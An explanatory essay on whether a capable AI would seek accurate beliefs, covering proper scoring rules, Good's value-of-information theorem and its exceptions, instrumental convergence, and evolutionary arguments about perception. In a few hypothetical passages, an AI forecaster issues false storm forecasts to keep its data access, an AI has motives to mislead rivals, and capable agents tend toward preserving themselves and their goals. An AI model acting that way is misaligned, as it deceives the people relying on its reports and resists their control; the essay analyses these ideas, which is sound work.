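# Would a capable AI pursue truth, and how much accuracy is worth its cost?

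## What it means for an AI to pursue truth

An artificial agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings, choosing its actions based on its beliefs about the world. Its goal and its beliefs can go wrong separately. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) describes a delivery drone that has a harmless goal but sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. Whether a very capable agent would work to correct its map, and how much effort that deserves, are questions about its beliefs. Much of the work that helps answer them is older than AI. Philosophers have long argued about what belief aims at, and in 1950 a meteorologist worked out a good way to grade forecasts.

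Philosophers have no agreed theory of belief, and some object to ascribing beliefs to software at all. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent an AI's beliefs as a probabilistic model of what causes what, and take no position on whether the system has a mind. For discussing accuracy, it is enough to define an agent's beliefs in this way, as the probabilities that guide what it does.

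### Four senses of the phrase

Saying that an AI that forecasts a city's weather "pursues truth" could mean any of four things. The AI could have any one of these properties without the other three.

A forecasting AI might have truth as a *final goal*, which means that it wants to know the weather for its own sake. Even if it has no other goal, its forecasts may be inaccurate or dishonest. With a week of data and a crude model of the atmosphere, its beliefs may be far off. And if the city cuts its satellite access whenever the outlook is dull, it has a reason to forecast storms it doesn't expect, so that it can keep learning about the weather.

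Truth might instead be an *instrumental goal*, something the forecaster wants because it helps with another goal. For example, a system that runs a wind farm for profit wants to know tomorrow's wind because it sells power a day ahead. It would lose interest if its contracts started paying a flat rate. The value of that information is what the system gains by learning the wind speed before it sells. Its beliefs may still be wrong, and it has a motive to mislead rival sellers about what it expects.

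Levine makes a similar distinction between two mathematical models of an agent. In the first, which is familiar from economics, the agent maximises expected utility, and information matters only for what it adds to the agent's plans. In the second, which comes from neuroscience, the objective itself includes a term for how much the agent expects to learn. Levine treats that term as a substitute for long planning that takes less computation. So a designer could have purely practical reasons to build an agent that values information directly.

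Training can also produce accurate beliefs in a system that doesn't have accuracy as a goal. For example, engineers can adjust a neural network's numerical weights until its predictions match past weather. The finished network may forecast very well, but nothing in this procedure requires it to want accuracy or anything else. The first stage of training a language model similarly improves its predictions of the next word or word fragment in human text. Levine adds that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt the reward as its own goal. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a compatible view of knowledge, on which a system can track the truth reliably without understanding it or intending to. An accurate weather network can still be part of a dishonest product. If other software raises the chance of rain because users dislike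 being caught in it, the published forecast won't match the network's accurate probabilities.

The remaining sense is *honesty*, which means reporting what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. An AI forecaster that doesn't know its wind gauge has jammed may honestly report that a windy day is calm. It can be honest without trying to find out whether its reports are true.

Friedl and colleagues separate honesty from *truthfulness*, which is saying what is in fact the case. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen with a 99% record. When the linesmen make a mistake, the referee makes an honest call that is false, and nobody in that position could have done better. Another referee wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes and overrules them on a day when they make no mistakes. That call is honest too, but the fault lies in the referee's own beliefs. They prove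 that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations settle the answer. The proof covers only settings in which the agent makes one decision and that decision affects nothing except its own score. The condition about observations matters because even a superb forecaster with too few gauges will get some days wrong.

### Measuring accuracy

In that study, an honest agent asserts the single answer it considers most probable, such as "the sun is shining". Weather forecasters usually give a probability instead, and "70% chance of rain" is neither true nor false in the ordinary way once the day is over. The accuracy of such a forecast is how close it came to what happened, which has to be measured with a scoring rule.

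The best-known rule comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", that is, into announcing whatever would score well in place of what they expected. For yes-or-no events, the form now in common use, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, takes the forecast probability p, codes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and computes

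(p − outcome)²

averaged over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so its values are twice as large.)

| Stated chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score for a forecaster who believes 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
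| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.2941 |

Raising the forecast probability of rain from 0.7 to 0.99 improves the score by about 0.09 if it rains and worsens it by about 0.49 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore worsens their expected score by exaggerating.

The same holds for every belief. Let q be the forecaster's real probability and p the one it states. By its own lights it expects a score of

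q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster says. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating their real probability. Rules with this property are called *strictly proper*. The Brier score is one of several, but replacing its square with the plain distance between forecast and outcome removes the property, and a forecaster who believes 0.7 then does best by announcing 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* shows that when exactly one of three possibilities must be true, assigning zero to all of them gets a better plain-distance score than assigning a third to each.

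A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to be honest, but an honest forecaster can still score badly. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and says so, but it rains on only 30% of such days. The forecaster expects an average score of 0.21 but gets 0.37, because the squared difference between 0.7 and 0.3 adds 0.16. Accuracy also requires more than matching the long-run frequency. Brier printed ten real forecasts from a run in which it rained three times. Their score, halved to fit the scale used here, was 0.095. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have matched the frequency exactly but earned a worse score of 0.21, because it doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

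### Believing truths and avoiding errors

A forecaster can always secure a Brier score of 0.25 by giving every event a probability of 0.5. Its forecasts will never be badly wrong, but they will be useless. William James described the same problem in ordinary belief in *The Will To Believe* (1897). He argued that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are two separate laws, and that a thinker's intellectual life will differ depending on which comes first. Believing everything takes in every falsehood along with every truth, while believing nothing avoids all error but gives up all knowledge. James was arguing against the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared this view to a general telling soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

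Treanor, in *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, quotes a modern version from the philosopher Wayne Riggs. A company tells its factory inspectors to ship many working widgets and no defective ones. Mr. Nervous ships a single widget all year, and it works. Ms. Careless ships 100,000, of which 10,000 are defective. Nobody can tell who did the better job until the company says how many good widgets make up for a bad one.

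We can write that exchange rate as a formula by giving a true belief the value R, a false belief the value −W, and suspended judgement zero. Believing something that has probability p is then worth pR − (1 − p)W on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds W/(R + W). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) works through a claim with probability 0.65. A thinker with R = 2 and W = 3 has a threshold of 0.6 and should believe the claim, while one with R = 1 and W = 2 has a threshold of about 0.67 and should suspend judgement. Both have the same evidence and assign the same probability, but the second minds being wrong more, relative to how much they value being right.

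An agent that works in probabilities can avoid some of this problem by reporting "0.65", but the city must eventually decide whether to issue a flood warning. James was more cautious than his comparison with the general suggests. He thought it wise to wait for the evidence where nothing forces a decision, as in most scientific questions, whereas a law court has to rule on the best evidence it can get. Pettigrew (2015), in *Jamesian Epistemology Formalised*, extends James's two commandments from outright belief to degrees of belief.

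Treanor thinks the standard picture is mistaken and that there is one truth goal rather than two. On this view, there seem to be two partly because we treat beliefs as items to count. That may well be right about the nature of belief, but a forecaster must still choose between missing more floods and raising more false alarms.

### Trivial truths

The idea that an agent should believe as many truths as it can has a worse problem, which is that it counts trivial truths as much as important ones. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, asks whether someone who declines to spend an evening memorising the phone book of Topeka, Kansas, has missed a chance at intellectual enrichment. Almost nobody wants to know whether there are 53 motes of dust on a desk. Logic provides trivial truths with even less effort. From "it rained on Monday", an agent can derive "it rained on Monday or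 the moon is made of cheese", and it can keep adding clauses for as long as it runs. A forecaster built to maximise its number of true beliefs could do this all day without observing the weather.

Grimm cites Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch, who hold that every truth has some value and that we neglect trivial ones only because we are limited or have more pressing things to do. Grimm replies that even an immortal would see no point in counting dust. That reply relies on a human sense of tedium, which an artificial agent might not share. A simpler argument applies to artificial agents too. There are endless truths to learn in a limited time, so an agent has to choose which to pursue first, and the goal of believing truths gives it no basis for choosing.

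People would rather learn how stars form than how far apart two grains of sand lie, and many philosophers conclude from such cases that inquirers want something besides truth, such as importance. In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor (2012) replies that the sentence about stars may contain more truth. Counting sentences is a poor way to measure truth, just as counting swigs is a poor way to measure whisky, because the amount in each can vary. This is a good objection to the philosophers' inference, but it gives an agent little practical help. Treanor offers no measure of how much truth a sentence contains, and without one nobody could follow the instruction "get as much truth as possible".

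So the aim has to be relative to a set of questions, some of which matter more than others. Philosophers who model belief formally call the set of propositions on which an agent has opinions its *agenda*, and they let the stakes vary within it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a true belief about the fundamental theory of physics scores 10 and a false one scores −20, while a belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park scores 1 if true and −2 if false. The confidence threshold for believing is two-thirds in both cases, but the stakes are ten times higher for the physics. Giving some truths more weight is compatible with treating truth as a fundamental value, a position Pritchard defends in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*.

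An agent that wants truth instrumentally seeks the truths that serve its other goals, such as wind speeds if it runs a wind farm. If an agent wants truth for its own sake, those goals don't determine which truths it seeks, so saying that it "values truth" is incomplete without specifying which truths.

### Capability and limits

"Sufficiently capable" means that an agent plans and learns well enough to notice and address false beliefs that hinder it, including in circumstances its training did not cover. It implies nothing about the agent's goals. Friedl and colleagues define a much stricter standard, the *robustly capable* agent, which acts in the best possible way under every change to its environment. For example, if a robustly capable weather forecaster learns that its wind gauge has jammed, it stops trusting the gauge and relies on its other instruments and on what is usual for the season.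 Real systems vary in how capable they are. Levine reports one rough measure, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes about half the time. It had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026.

"Bounded resources" means that time, memory, computation and energy are limited. Friedl and colleagues ignore these limits by assuming that their agents make the best possible use of what they know. Levine considers the similar assumption in economics a serious drawback, because updating exactly on evidence takes a lot of resources. Bounded rationality is the study of how to choose well within such limits.

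The first remaining question is whether a sufficiently capable AI would try to hold accurate beliefs on the questions that matter to it, either because accuracy serves its other goals or because it values truth for its own sake. The second is how accurate it should try to be, given that inference and checking use energy and other resources.

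## Why almost any goal gives a reason to learn, and when it does not

A wind farm operator seeking profit would check a free forecast before signing a contract to sell tomorrow's power. A theorem in decision theory explains why. If an agent meets certain conditions, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected value of its choice, whatever its goal. The theorem's implications for advanced AIs are less clear, because a real agent can fail to meet any one of those conditions.

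### The puzzle behind the theorem

The theorem began as an answer to a puzzle about probability, whose history Torsell (2024) tells in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Some philosophers, including John Maynard Keynes, held that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On this view, a racehorse has one probability of winning given only its jockey, and another given its jockey, its past results and the state of the track. Both are correct, so the puzzle is why a gambler should prefer the one that uses more evidence. Keynes found a closely related question "highly perplexing" in 1921, and A. J. Ayer raised it again in 1957.

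The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already published an answer in 1931. Her argument concerns a long series of bets, which Torsell illustrates with coins from a bag. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%, and the average over the bag is 50%, so two-fifths of the coins are red. Someone who bets $1 at even odds without seeing the colour can expect to break even. If they see the colour, they will bet on heads for red coins and tails for blue ones, and can expect to gain 60 cents on each red coin and 40 cents on each blue one, an average of 48 cents a toss.

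Hosiasson gave two versions of the argument. One assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, so the informed bettor actually ends up richer. The other drops most of that assumption and compares only what the bettor expects to gain. She granted that this justifies a preference for more evidence "only from a pragmatistic point of view", meaning that evidence is good because it brings gains.

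Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that stayed unpublished for decades, and L. J. Savage proved another in 1954. Philosophers usually cite the version in a three-page 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good's version covers any finite set of options, while Hosiasson's covers only repeated bets. All the probabilities in Good's version are the agent's own degrees of belief.

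### One decision in numbers

Suppose the wind farm's operator thinks there is a 70% chance of enough wind tomorrow (state S). The operator can sign contract A, which pays 100 in S and nothing otherwise, or contract B, which always pays 60. If the operator has to choose now, it signs A, which pays 70 on average.

With a perfect forecast, the farm would sign A on windy days and B on calm ones, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. It should therefore pay up to 18 for the forecast.

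Now suppose it can get only a cheap forecast that is right 90% of the time in both wind and calm. The forecast will be wind with probability 0.66 (0.63 correct and 0.03 wrong) and calm with probability 0.34 (0.27 correct and 0.07 wrong). Each contract's expected income is then the sum of two parts, one from each forecast.

| | Forecast of wind | Forecast of calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A | 63 | 7 | 70 |
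| Contract B | 39.6 | 20.4 | 60 |
| Better contract in each column | 63 | 20.4 | 83.4 |

Without the forecast, the farm has to pick one row and take its total. The forecast lets it pick the better entry in each column, which raises the value of the decision from 70 to 83.4.

The perfect forecast is worth only 4.6 more than the cheap one. On 7% of days the cheap forecast predicts calm but the wind blows, so the farm earns 60 when it could have earned 100. On another 3% it predicts wind but the day is calm, so the farm earns nothing when it could have earned 60. Averaged over all days, these mistakes cost 2.8 and 1.8. If the perfect forecast costs 5 more than the cheap one, the farm should buy the cheap one, even though it is wrong one day in ten.

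The theorem is about expected value, so evidence can still mislead on a given day. Looking at the cheap forecast lowers the farm's earnings by 40 on 7 days in 100, but raises them by 60 on 27.

### The proof

The general proof follows the table. Let the agent choose among acts a, and let h range over the hypotheses about the world that matter to it. Write u(a, h) for how much it values doing a if h is true. Before choosing, it can make an observation, exactly one of whose possible results e will occur. For each act and each result, define

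V(a, e) = Σₕ P(h and e) · u(a, h),

which is the entry in row a and column e.

1. If the agent chooses now, it must take the same act whatever the result would have been. The probability of h is the sum of P(h and e) over all the results, so an act's expected utility is the total of its row. Choosing now is worth maxₐ Σₑ V(a, e).
2. If the agent looks first and finds e, its probability for each hypothesis becomes P(h | e), the probability of h given e. It picks the act with the highest expected utility by these new probabilities.
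3. Before looking, the agent weights the value of that choice by P(e), the chance of finding e. Because P(e) · P(h | e) = P(h and e), looking first is worth Σₑ maxₐ V(a, e).
4. In every column, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry for the act that the agent would choose now. Adding up the columns gives

Σₑ maxₐ V(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ V(a, e).

The difference between the two sides is the value of the information. It is zero if one act is among the best whatever the agent learns, and positive otherwise. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this result to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total income does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one regime on the whole country.

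The proof puts no restriction on u. It works equally well for an agent that wants profit, paperclips or world peace. But it does rely on several assumptions about the agent and the evidence:

- The agent has a single probability for each hypothesis and maximises expected utility.
- It is certain that it will *conditionalise*, which means replacing P(h) with P(h | e) when it learns e, and that it will then choose the best act.
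- The evidence is true and free. Looking leaves the same acts available, with the same payoffs.
- Neither looking nor acting changes the relevant facts or gives the agent news about them.
- The possible results exclude one another, and the agent can tell which one it got.
- Deduction is free, so the agent can work out what the evidence implies at no cost.

### Learning only what could change a decision

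Information has instrumental value only if it might change what the agent does. If the forecast were right just 60% of the time, the probability of wind would be about 0.61 even after a forecast of calm, and the flat contract is better only when that probability is below 0.6. The farm would therefore sign contract A whatever the forecast. It has no reason to look at such a forecast, even though the forecast carries some information about the wind.

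A similar theorem holds for expected accuracy. If announcing a probability is the act and the Brier score is the payoff, with lower scores counting as better, the proof shows that free evidence never worsens an agent's expected score. Under a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score, the best announcement changes whenever the agent's probability does. Any evidence that might shift the probability therefore improves expected accuracy, even if no contract depends on it.

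| Accuracy of forecast | Expected income | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 70 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 70 | 0.203 |
| 75% | 76.5 | 0.164 |
| 90% | 83.4 | 0.084 |
| 100% | 88 | 0 |

An agent that wanted accurate beliefs about the wind for their own sake would use the 60% forecast, but the profit-seeking farm would not. The theorem implies only that counting dust or memorising a phone book would do no harm if it were free, so it gives the farm no reason to do either.

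This limit is less strict for an agent that doesn't know what decisions it will face. A general-purpose assistant may have reason to learn facts that make no difference to its current task, because one of them might matter to the next. The value of each fact is still instrumental and depends on how likely it is to change a later choice.

### From the theorem to AIs that seek knowledge

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 argued that very different AIs would want some of the same things, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. An agent can achieve almost any final goal more easily if it survives, keeps its goals, improves itself and acquires resources. Bostrom's list also includes better cognition and better technology. Good's theorem seems to support a version of the claim for knowledge, that a capable agent will seek it whatever the agent's goals, because free evidence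 helps or does no harm.

That conclusion does not follow, because something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue, a distinction Gallow draws in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but most people sensibly don't try to become one, because trying takes years and usually fails. An AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible might check whether the shop is open, but it has no need to enhance its cognition first, which would just delay the milk.

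People sometimes reply that a superintelligence would acquire knowledge so easily that the costs would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that its costs are low without knowing its desires. This is a fair warning, but the reply is partly right. If the milk AI cares only about delay, faster thinking lowers the cost of checking the opening hours by the AI's own standards. But greater capability can't ensure that all learning has a low cost, and a more capable agent may also have better uses for its time.

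Gallow then tests instrumental convergence mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and models our ignorance by sampling her desires at random, without favouring one possible world over another. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, she tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that leave more choices open later, and, in many decisions, acts that preserve her desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. If anything, enhancement may leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she would choose afterwards.

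These results do not contradict Good's theorem, because Gallow lets Sia's desires concern anything, including whether she learns. Random desires are as likely to make her dislike looking at a forecast as to make her enjoy it, whereas Good assumes that the agent does not mind looking. That assumption is more plausible for an AI built to deliver pizza or sell power, which probably cares about deliveries or sales and is roughly indifferent to learning for its own sake. Gallow grants that a trained AI may be more likely to want to do its task than to have some random desire, but sets the point aside for the sake of argument.

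The bias towards keeping choices open also somewhat supports learning first. A farm that acts now has two options, signing A or signing B. If it looks at the forecast first, it has four plans: sign A either way, sign B either way, follow the forecast, or do the opposite. All else equal, an agent with random desires should lean towards looking first.

The theorem therefore supports the prediction that a capable AI will seek information if the expected improvement in its decisions is worth more to it than what it gives up to get that information. An AI with an ambitious, open-ended goal will probably meet that condition often, because so many facts could affect what it should do. An AI with a small task may meet it a few times and then stop looking.

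### Doubting one's own reasoning

Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalise. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that no agent should be certain of this. He gives the example of Ann, a gambler who can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias. She has no idea which side it favours, so for now she expects no gain from betting either way. If she sees the first toss land heads, she should put the chance of another head at two-thirds. A bet on heads that wins or loses $1 is then worth 33 cents on average.

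But Ann suspects that she might overreact, becoming more than 90% sure of heads and choosing a riskier bet that wins $2 or loses $10. By her present probabilities, that bet would lose $2 on average. (Neth has her reach exactly 90%, but the two bets are equally attractive at that point, so the example needs slightly more confidence.) If Ann puts the chance of overreacting above one in seven, she does better not to watch the first toss, even though watching is free and the result is relevant. Her doubt is enough to make watching a bad prospect, even if she would in fact reason perfectly every time.

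Neth proves that this problem is general if an agent's departures from conditionalising are unrelated to which act is really best. Under that assumption, an agent's doubt about its own updating never raises the value of information, and even the slightest doubt means there is some possible decision in which the agent should refuse free evidence. Neth notes that AI agents, like anything made of physical parts, can malfunction. An agent that gave malfunction zero probability would be worse off in another way, because no evidence could ever convince it that it had malfunctioned.

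This result is quite weak because it shows only that some such decision exists. If Ann put the chance of overreacting at one in a thousand, watching the toss would still be worth about 33 cents. She would refuse to watch only if the bet had far worse losses. A more capable AI could have good grounds for trusting its own updating, so it should refuse free evidence less often, but it will never reach the certainty that Good assumed.

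Manipulation may be harder to overcome. Neth points out that a manipulative person can be worth avoiding even if they say only true things, if the listener expects to draw the wrong conclusions from what they say. A capable AI would be harder to fool, but the people or systems trying to fool it may also be more capable.

### Observations that overlap

Ahmed and Salow find a different exception. In their example, a clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no marks on its face. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position, so if it points at 53, they can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. They can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins.

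Before looking, they think each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. If they glance at the clock when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so they think "even" is two-thirds likely and buy that bet, which loses because 53 is odd. Looking leads them to buy the losing bet at all the other positions too, so anyone who knows this beforehand should refuse to look.

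The theorem doesn't apply because the possible results overlap. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52 to 54 open, and if it is at 52, a glance leaves 51 to 53 open. The observer can't tell which result they got, because if they could, they could work out the hand's exact position. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow leave that dispute open, since they aim only to show that the theorem is less obvious than it looks. The example also depends on how blurred the glance is. If a hand at 53 left the observer 80% confident in 53, they would buy the winning bet and so do better by looking.

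Good engineering can probably remove this exception. A digital camera produces a definite set of numbers, and a system that stores them can identify which set it received. If it also knows how the numbers depend on the hand's position, its possible observations no longer overlap. Even a very capable neural network might have the observer's problem, though, if its later reasoning can't access what its earlier processing detected.

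### Attitudes to risk and unknown odds

The theorem also fails for agents that don't maximise expected utility. Ahmed and Salow use an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No agent that maximises expected utility could have both preferences.

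Suppose a lottery with 100 tickets settles these gambles, and people can first learn whether the winning ticket is among the eleven that make a difference. If it isn't, their options pay the same. If it is, the two choices become identical, so they can't still prefer the $5 million option in one and the $1 million option in the other. In at least one of the choices, learning this can only move them towards an option they now reject, so judged by their current preferences, they would do better not to learn it.

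Unknown odds cause a similar problem. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) consider an agent whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability and must be represented by a set of probabilities. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss picks an urn, and the agent can bet on drawing a black marble from it, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. The overall chance of black is exactly one-half, so the bet's expected value is 1.

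Now the agent learns which urn the coin picked. That urn might contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the probability of black widens from one-half to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value widens to the range from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its worst case will refuse the bet and get nothing. Foreseeing this, it would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid finding out.

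Bradley and Steele reply that the worst-case rule is at fault. They favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability in the agent's set. Under this rule, an agent may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to. This is an improvement, but they still find it hard to defend allowing such payments. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, whom Neth quotes, say that standard Bayesian decision theory with a single set of precise probabilities is the only theory they know of that never allows them. Neth's example shows that even this theory rules them out only if the agent has no self-doubt.

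More intelligence alone would not remove either exception. More computation can't settle how much an agent should dislike risk, and the agent can't work out how the marbles are divided without more evidence. An agent that starts with one precise probability avoids the urn problem. If it treats the two colours symmetrically, its probability of black stays at one-half after it learns which urn the coin picked, so it still takes the bet. Whether advanced AIs will be like this depends on how developers build and train them. Other agents could also put some pressure on them, since a bookmaker could charge an agent with Allais's preferences for keeping it ignorant. But Ahmed and Salow note that such bookmakers are rare and that the agent could avoid them.

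Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that holds in both the clock case and Allais's gambles. A rational agent will make its *act* depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. For instance, the wind farm could sign a contract that pays 100 if the wind blows and 60 if it doesn't, without consulting a forecast. The agent can still choose an act that ignores the answer, so the extra options can't make it worse off.

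Most goals may only give an agent a reason to want its actions to fit the facts. Forming a true belief is often the easiest way to achieve that, but sometimes an automatic mechanism is enough.

### When looking reveals something about the agent

The theorem assumes that an observation gives the agent no information beyond the answer to its question. This assumption can fail if someone has predicted what the agent will do. In *Rain*, a case from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes, one black and one white. If the predictor expected the agent to look out of the window, the black box holds $1 and the white box is empty. Otherwise, the white box holds $2 and the black box is empty. The agent thinks these two possibilities are equally likely.

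If the agent doesn't check the weather, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it does check, it learns whether it is raining, which is irrelevant, and that it is the kind of agent that checks. It concludes that the predictor expected this, so it takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by its original probabilities. An agent that judges acts purely by what they cause, as *causal decision theory* recommends, should therefore refuse to check.

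The main rival, *evidential decision theory*, recommends the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Its followers have reason to avoid information too. In Gallow's example, Sia wants only paperclips, and programmers who have studied her code have predicted perfectly whether she will later hand over one paperclip. If they predicted that she would, they have already given her 100. She can give up 90 paperclips now to avoid learning what they predicted.

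If Sia learns the prediction, handing over a paperclip can no longer be evidence that she received 100, so she will keep it. The programmers will have foreseen this, and she ends up with nothing. If she stays ignorant, handing over the paperclip is evidence that she has already received 100, so she hands it over. After giving up 90 to stay ignorant and 1 at the end, she has 9 left. An evidential decision theorist who anticipates her own later choices will therefore give up something she values to avoid learning the prediction.

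Sia would do much better if she could commit in advance to handing over the paperclip whatever she learned. She would then avoid the fee and end up with 99 paperclips. An agent that sticks to its best plan, even when breaking it would look better later, gets the same result. So a more capable AI can escape this exception if it can make reliable commitments. Better foresight alone would not help, because foresight leads Sia to give up 90 paperclips. AIs may face such cases more often than people do, because others can inspect an AI's code or run copies of it to see how it behaves.

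### When others know what the agent knows

Information can also hurt an agent by changing how others treat it, even without a perfect predictor. Suppose two wind farms lie in different valleys, and tomorrow exactly one valley will get wind, with equal chances. The farm with wind will earn 100 and the other nothing. Each farm needs 40 to make a loan payment, so they plan to split their income and take 50 each.

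Now one of them can look at a free and perfect forecast before they sign, but the other will know that it looked. The informed farm would want to split only if its own valley will be calm. The other farm realises this and refuses any offer. Each farm then has a 50% chance of defaulting on its loan, whereas without the forecast both were certain to pay. The farm with the forecast would give up 10 to prove that it had not looked.

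If the agent could look at the forecast in secret, looking would do it no harm. It could split the income if its valley were going to be calm and keep everything if not. The harm comes from the other farm's response, which changes the agent's options. Good's theorem doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that looking leaves the agent's options and payoffs unchanged. A defender of the theorem can reasonably say that this evidence was never free, but the exception still matters in practice, because an agent deciding whether to look has to consider the harm that other people's reactions could do.

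A more capable AI may be more exposed to this problem. If it forecasts very well, others will tend to assume it already knows the answer and may refuse to deal with it, even if it has never looked. To avoid this, it could sign agreements before the evidence arrives, or let its partners verify what it has and hasn't seen.

Good's argument also doesn't apply to decisions about what *others* should learn, as he pointed out in a 1974 paper that Neth cites. The informed farm gains from learning that its own valley will be calm, but loses if its neighbour learns it too. An agent can therefore have a strong reason to improve its own beliefs and an equally strong reason to keep what it learns to itself.

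## Whether capable action requires accurate beliefs

Good's theorem concerns agents that act on probabilities about the world, but an agent might not need such probabilities if a useful fiction guided its actions just as well. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that animals have evolved to rely on such fictions. If they are right, a capable AI might not need accurate beliefs either. The main evidence against that conclusion comes from agents with many different goals.

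### Perception as an interface

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue icon in the corner of the screen helps a user open a file, though the file itself is neither blue nor in a corner. The icon is useful because it hides the computer's complexity. According to the *interface theory of perception*, the colours and shapes that animals see may likewise guide action without resembling anything real.

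They test the idea with evolutionary games. In one of the simplest, animals choose among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. Truth perceivers see the exact amounts. Simple perceivers see green if a territory has more than some threshold amount and red if it doesn't. Seeing more takes time and energy, so truth perceivers choose second and use more energy. By the paper's formulas, a simple perceiver with the best threshold gets 69.7 units on average when it chooses first, compared with 50.5 for a random choice and 75.5 for perfect sight. One bit of information therefore provides most of the benefit of seeing everything. The extra time and energy that truth perceivers use can outweigh the rest of the benefit, in which case they die out.

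Simple perceivers still see accurately whether the amount of food exceeds a threshold. The more radical claim concerns payoffs that peak at a middling amount of a resource, as with water, where too little causes thirst and too much causes drowning. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022), which criticises the interface theory, illustrates this claim with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. Suppose there are eleven levels of salt, and the payoffs for laying eggs at them, from lowest to highest, are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog sees every pool as either red or green.

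| How the frog sees pools | Average payoff of a red pool | Average payoff of a green pool |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to quantity (levels 1–5 red, 6–11 green) | 9.2 | 11 |
| Tuned to payoff (levels 4–8 green, the rest red) | 4 | 17.6 |

When both colours are available, the frog tuned to payoff does much better, although it can't tell fresh water from brine. Its advantage depends on there being only two colours. A frog that could tell all eleven salt levels apart would know which was best for its eggs, and would lose nothing by seeing salt accurately.

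### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues make a more general argument in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compare two perceivers that apply Bayes's rule to the same signals. The "Truth" perceiver finds the most probable state of the world behind each signal, then picks the signal whose state has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" perceiver averages the payoffs of all the possible states behind each signal, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the signal with the highest average.

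In their example, an animal chooses between two signals, either of which could come from any of three foods.

| Food | Payoff | Probability given signal 1 | Probability given signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The Truth perceiver takes signal 1 to mean food B and signal 2 to mean food C, so it picks signal 1, which is worth 5 on average. The Fitness-only perceiver picks signal 2, which is worth 6.6 because it brings a better chance of the rich food A.

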